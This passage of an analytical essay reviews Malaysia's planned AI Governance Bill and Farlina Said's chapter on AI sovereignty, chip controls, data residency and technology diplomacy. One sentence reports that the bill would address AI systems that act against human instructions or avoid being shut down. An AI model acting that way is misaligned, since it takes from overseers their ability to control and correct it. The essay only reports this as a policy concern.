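Malaysia is also moving towards binding law, though more slowly than Gobind predicted. He called the AI Governance Bill nearly complete in November 2025, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). Yet MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* invited outside organisations to submit proposals by 14 April 2026. NAIO held a public consultation from 10 to 31 July. In September Gobind said the bill would be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In late November he told parliament what the bill would contain.

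NAIO's plan, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) summarises it, has much in common with the white paper. A central AI authority would set baseline standards and could delegate powers to sector regulators. The plan would also include a sandbox and require developers and the organisations that use their systems to report incidents, including near misses. Rahmat Lim & Partners explain that those reports would build a repository of technical records.

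Said and Nabilah wanted to map harms before legislating, whereas NAIO wants a law that would help it map them. NAIO also thinks relying on separate sector frameworks leads to fragmented standards. It now sees fragmentation as a reason for a statute rather than for a coordinator, as the white paper had. NAIO's view seems right, because a coordinator without legal powers can't make a reluctant company report anything.

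The proposed risk tiers are less convincing. The bill would ban AI systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm, and would class as high-risk those that could cause harm without such intent. Few developers of dangerous products intend the harm. The workshop's legal group had listed the difficulty of proving intent or malice among its challenges. Nobody voted for it, but the problem now affects the bill's only outright ban. The EU bans particular uses instead, so prosecutors have less to prove. That approach is also closer to the white paper's advice to identify unacceptable harms.

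It is also unclear whether the bill would bind the government as fully as Said and Nabilah wanted. It would exempt systems used solely for national defence or security. In their summaries, the law firms mention no general exemption for public bodies, but they do not confirm that ministries would have the same duties as companies. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a cybersecurity professor featured by Universiti Malaya (2026), has called for narrow definitions of the exemptions. Under a broad definition, a welfare agency's fraud detector could be exempted as a security system.

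The bill's scope has grown beyond the deepfakes and biased decisions that dominated the white paper's discussion of harm. In October 2026 Gobind said the bill would deal with AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. In November he said the government was working on crisis protocols for risks such as children's emotional dependence on AI companions.

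Farlina does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill. Her closest remarks, reported by VietnamPlus, were about digital governance in general. She said that Malaysia had already developed the legislation and suggested sustained technology diplomacy as a next step.

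## The 2026 essay on Malaysia's AI strategy and foreign technology

"Malaysia's AI Journey" is Farlina Said's chapter in the volume that Nachiappan edited for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore and the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. Her 2024 white paper dealt with how Malaysia should regulate AI, and here she considers how much control the country can have when foreign companies supply most of the technology. She argues that Malaysia's main challenge is to balance this dependence against its wish for effective governance and AI sovereignty, meaning control over the models, data, hardware and law it relies on.

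She cites a Digital Ministry estimate that AI could add RM13 billion to RM20 billion a year to the economy by 2030, or 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). GDP includes profits that foreign owners make in Malaysia and take home, so the estimate does not measure how much Malaysians would keep.

### Strengths and gaps

Semiconductors are the oldest of the strengths she lists. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, its first outside the United States, and Malaysia used free trade zones and fiscal incentives to attract other chipmakers. Malaysia is now the world's sixth-largest semiconductor exporter and handles roughly 13 per cent of global assembly, testing and packaging. These are the last steps in making a chip, after other companies have designed it and printed its circuits, so the industry gives Malaysia jobs and engineers but not its own AI processors. The government wants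 to move into design, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay the British firm Arm US$250 million over ten years for chip designs and technology, according to Yusof (2025), in *Farlina Said was quoted in Benar News*.

Malaysia is also well connected, with internet access reaching 99 per cent in urban areas and 95.3 per cent in rural ones by 2023. Data centres attracted RM144.4 billion of investment between 2021 and June 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google among the main investors. Farlina rightly counts this investment as a strength, but it is also a large part of the dependence she worries about.

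Malaysia does less well at producing AI. Stanford University's Global Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' AI activity, ranks it 26th of 36. Malaysia did well on responsible AI and internet speed but had few AI publications, citations, grants and open-source projects. Spending on research and development fell from 1.04 per cent of GDP in 2018 to 0.95 per cent in 2020, then rose to 1.01 per cent by 2022. The goal for 2030 is 3.5 per cent. Over 60 per cent of businesses are still at basic levels of digitalisation.

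Farlina partly attributes the low research spending to small firms, which make up 96.1 per cent of businesses and often can't afford research. That explains little, because small firms dominate in nearly every country, including South Korea, which spends far more on research. Large firms probably matter more, and many of Malaysia's large technology firms are foreign and do most of their research elsewhere.

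She contradicts herself on talent. In the body of the chapter, she writes that Malaysia is in the early stages of cultivating it, and that jobs such as software developer have appeared on the national list of critical occupations in most years since 2015. In the conclusion, she writes that Malaysia has "a robust talent pipeline". She may have been thinking of semiconductor engineers, but she doesn't say so, and her evidence supports the first judgement.

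In the volume's introduction, Nachiappan and Dandy Rafitrandi acknowledge that the essays pay relatively little attention to job losses, surveillance and energy use. This is true of Farlina's essay. She cites an estimate from TalentCorp, a government agency, that AI, digitalisation and the green economy will strongly affect 620,000 jobs by 2029, but she does not discuss how many might disappear. She also leaves out surveillance and data centres' electricity use. Omitting electricity use is more serious for her argument, because she counts the investment in data centres without setting any costs against it.

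Data centres may not replace many lost jobs either. Yusof reported government figures of RM141.7 billion in approved digital investment between January and October 2024, with 41,078 jobs created, or about RM3.4 million per job.

### Buying, building and adapting AI

Farlina describes a dilemma between adopting existing AI, which brings benefits quickly, and paying to develop Malaysian models. She suggests that small open models could be a third option. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical settings a model learns in training, so a Malaysian company can download them and train the model further on its own data.

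Her main example of building is MaLLaM (Malaysia Large Language Model). *MaLLaM* (Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues, 2024) describes training three versions from scratch on 349 gigabytes of data, the largest with 5 billion weights. They found that the versions tuned to follow instructions performed competitively with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI had already surpassed. But Farlina points out that the training relied on Nvidia's A100 processors and on cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, all American companies.

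How much this matters depends on when the supply stops. The team has published MaLLaM's weights, so the US government cannot recall copies already on computers in Malaysia. But losing access to American chips would make it hard to train a successor or serve millions of users. Farlina does not distinguish between these cases, though a government would need to when deciding where to spend its money.

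Her example of adapting foreign technology is NurAI, a chatbot for questions of Islamic law. The Malaysian company Zetrix built it on a model from China's DeepSeek, which sent a team to help. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked NurAI three times about human rights in Xinjiang and each time got a variation on Beijing's official position. One answer relayed the Chinese government's description of the allegations as the "biggest lie of the century".

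Some other questions produced the official Chinese line on one attempt and international views on another. When the researchers repeated a question about China's human rights reputation on 11 December 2025, about two weeks after first asking it, the answers were much more balanced and included information from CNN. Farlina notes that such answers can be corrected, and someone had apparently corrected the earlier ones.

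She concludes that a DeepSeek model may not be "culturally attuned" to Malaysia. NurAI's developers fitted their model to conservative local values. Asked how to protect the rights of LGBT Malaysians, it advised them to "draw closer to Allah" and reform their sexual orientation, in keeping with Malaysian law, which criminalises same-sex relationships. But it still repeated Beijing's positions on China, a problem that a test of cultural fit alone would have missed.

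China Media Project found similar problems in the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, in research for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. Qwen3 refused questions that the older Qwen2.5 had answered. On Xinjiang, Qwen3 aggressively defended the Chinese government in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi. A Malaysian company that adapts such a model would therefore have to test it in every language its customers use, and again whenever it moves to a newer version. This testing is still far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

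### Data and jurisdiction

Farlina writes that sovereignty has several meanings in Malaysian policy, which often concern control and jurisdiction. She cites the government's cloud computing guidelines, which favour data residency over strict data localisation, depending on how much risk is acceptable.

She does not define the two terms, and their use varies. Data residency generally means storing data in a chosen country while allowing some copies or processing abroad. Strict localisation means the law requires the data to stay in the country. Under a residency rule, a hospital could keep its patient records in Johor and send some to an AI service in Singapore for analysis, which strict localisation would forbid.

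Residency suits a country that wants to be ASEAN's digital hub, since Malaysia can hardly ask its neighbours to send it their data while forbidding its own data to leave. It also fits Farlina's 2024 criticism of localisation as an obstacle to trade. But neither residency nor localisation determines which government can give orders to the company holding the data. A commentary from ISIS Malaysia (2025) warns that American cloud providers remain subject to their home government's jurisdiction and political influence.

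The commentary supports a partial remedy, the RM2 billion "sovereign AI cloud" that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced in his 2026 budget speech. The government would control this computing infrastructure and keep it in Malaysia, so it would no longer need a foreign operator for the data stored there. It would probably still need foreign chips, because the country's data centres depend heavily on imported hardware.

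Orlowski warns in *The Sovereignty Trap* that calls for "sovereign AI" can prioritize owning technology over controlling it. Farlina mostly avoids this mistake because she does not assume Malaysia must own everything it uses. But she does not rank the kinds of control by importance, and Malaysia cannot afford all of them.

### Active non-alignment and chip controls

Farlina connects these choices to active non-alignment, the foreign policy under which Malaysia engages with all the major powers to keep as much freedom of action as it can. China is its largest trading partner. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are investing RM49.1 billion over periods ending as late as 2038, and the United States is the third-largest market for Malaysia's semiconductor exports. She calls Malaysia's approach to technology "agnostic", with cost and practicality as key considerations. Malaysia has been willing to explore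 DeepSeek while welcoming American data centres.

She recognises that the rivalry between the two powers makes it hard to choose a "stack", the chips, cloud services and models that work together. She advises Malaysia to join forums that develop common standards, clarify cybersecurity practices and strengthen the protection of intellectual property. Common standards would make it easier to switch suppliers, but they would not help much if Washington refused to license the chips. The chapter offers no plan for that.

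Farlina came closest to discussing it in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced new limits on exports of advanced chips. Then a fellow at ISIS Malaysia, she told BenarNews that the limits were "likely to slow down activities in the semiconductor sector", including activities linked to data centres, as Yusof reported. The Trump administration dropped the limits that May, before their main requirements took effect, so her forecast was never properly tested.

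Malaysia already has less freedom to choose its chips than its other technology. The Tech for Good Institute's *Unpacking Sovereign AI* reports that a May 2025 announcement that a national AI project would use Huawei's Ascend chips caused controversy, and that the government then backed away from the announcement. Farlina mentions that Malaysian start-ups have worked with Huawei on using its chips but leaves out the government's retreat.

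Two months later Malaysia introduced its own controls on advanced AI chips. The trade ministry said they were necessary to stop people from using Malaysia to get round American export controls, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. Baker McKenzie explains that a permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. Malaysia therefore cannot approve a shipment of American chips until Washington has. The rule leaves out most trade because it applies only where there may be a link to weapons of mass destruction, but it is still awkward for a non-aligned country.

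Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hassan, said in 2025 that the space for neutrality was shrinking, particularly in trade, technology and regional security. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* quotes him and argues that a country with balanced trade overall can still lose policy freedom through dependence in particular sectors. If chip controls tighten, Malaysia will most likely stay non-aligned in its choice of AI models, since it can download both American and Chinese ones, but have to follow US rules on the most advanced chips.

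### Technology diplomacy

In the chapter's conclusion, Farlina names "limited accountability among AI actors" as another threat to Malaysia's ambitions, though she says little about it before then. Her remarks on online safety in early 2026 are more specific.

In January 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had repeatedly used it to make obscene and non-consensual images. The regulator had sent notices to xAI and the social network X on 3 and 8 January and found their responses insufficient, as Fortune (2026) reported.

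Malaysia had just strengthened its powers over such companies. The Online Safety Act 2025 came into force on 1 January. A "deeming provision" also took effect that day, placing large foreign platforms under Malaysian jurisdiction even if they have no presence in the country, according to Bernama's *BHEUU Welcomes Deeming Provision As Key To Enforcing Online Safety Act 2025* (2025).

VietnamPlus, citing local media, reported that Farlina argued for technology diplomacy because national laws have limited effect. Jurisdiction has limits, each platform has its own principles for developing AI, and the legal basis for governing image generators adds a further complication. Countries have also not agreed on how to tackle child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. The deeming provision shows the limits of jurisdiction, since it establishes in Malaysian law that X must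 obey but cannot make anyone in California answer a notice. In her chapter, Farlina suggests that like-minded countries agree on principles so that they can negotiate with companies from a stronger position.

The Communications and Multimedia Content Forum of Malaysia called on the country to criminalise AI tools that undress people in images. Its chief executive, Mediha Mahmood, said platforms must be legally liable for harm that their AI tools enable.

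The Grok case gives some support to both approaches. Indonesia and the Philippines also banned the chatbot, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Fitriani and Pieter Pandie write in their chapter of Nachiappan's edited volume that Indonesia restored access only after X committed to safeguards. Notices alone had not satisfied Malaysia's regulator, whereas a ban gave governments something to bargain with. Nothing shows that the three countries coordinated, but a company has more reason to give way when it loses several markets within weeks than when it loses one.

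Malaysia's wish for investment may weaken its bargaining position, because a government trying to attract technology companies may hesitate to threaten them. Farlina observes that trade priorities shape how the country governs AI and traces this to the guarantees it gave investors in the Multimedia Super Corridor, a technology zone from the 1990s. Malaysia still offers digital companies tax exemptions.

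In August 2026, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching gave a diagnosis similar to Farlina's. According to The Star's *Tech firms urged to toe Malaysia’s online safety line* (2026), she said the legal framework was sufficient and the main challenge was how far platforms were willing to cooperate. She added that some platforms still did not comply, although they knew they could face heavy financial penalties.

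By late May, Malaysia's regulator had already held 37 meetings in six months with platforms, enforcement agencies and outside verifiers, according to MLex's *Malaysia outlines engagement with platforms under online safety push* (2026). Joint bargaining with other governments would add more than further talks between Malaysia and the companies. Farlina has not specified which governments should take part or what they should demand.
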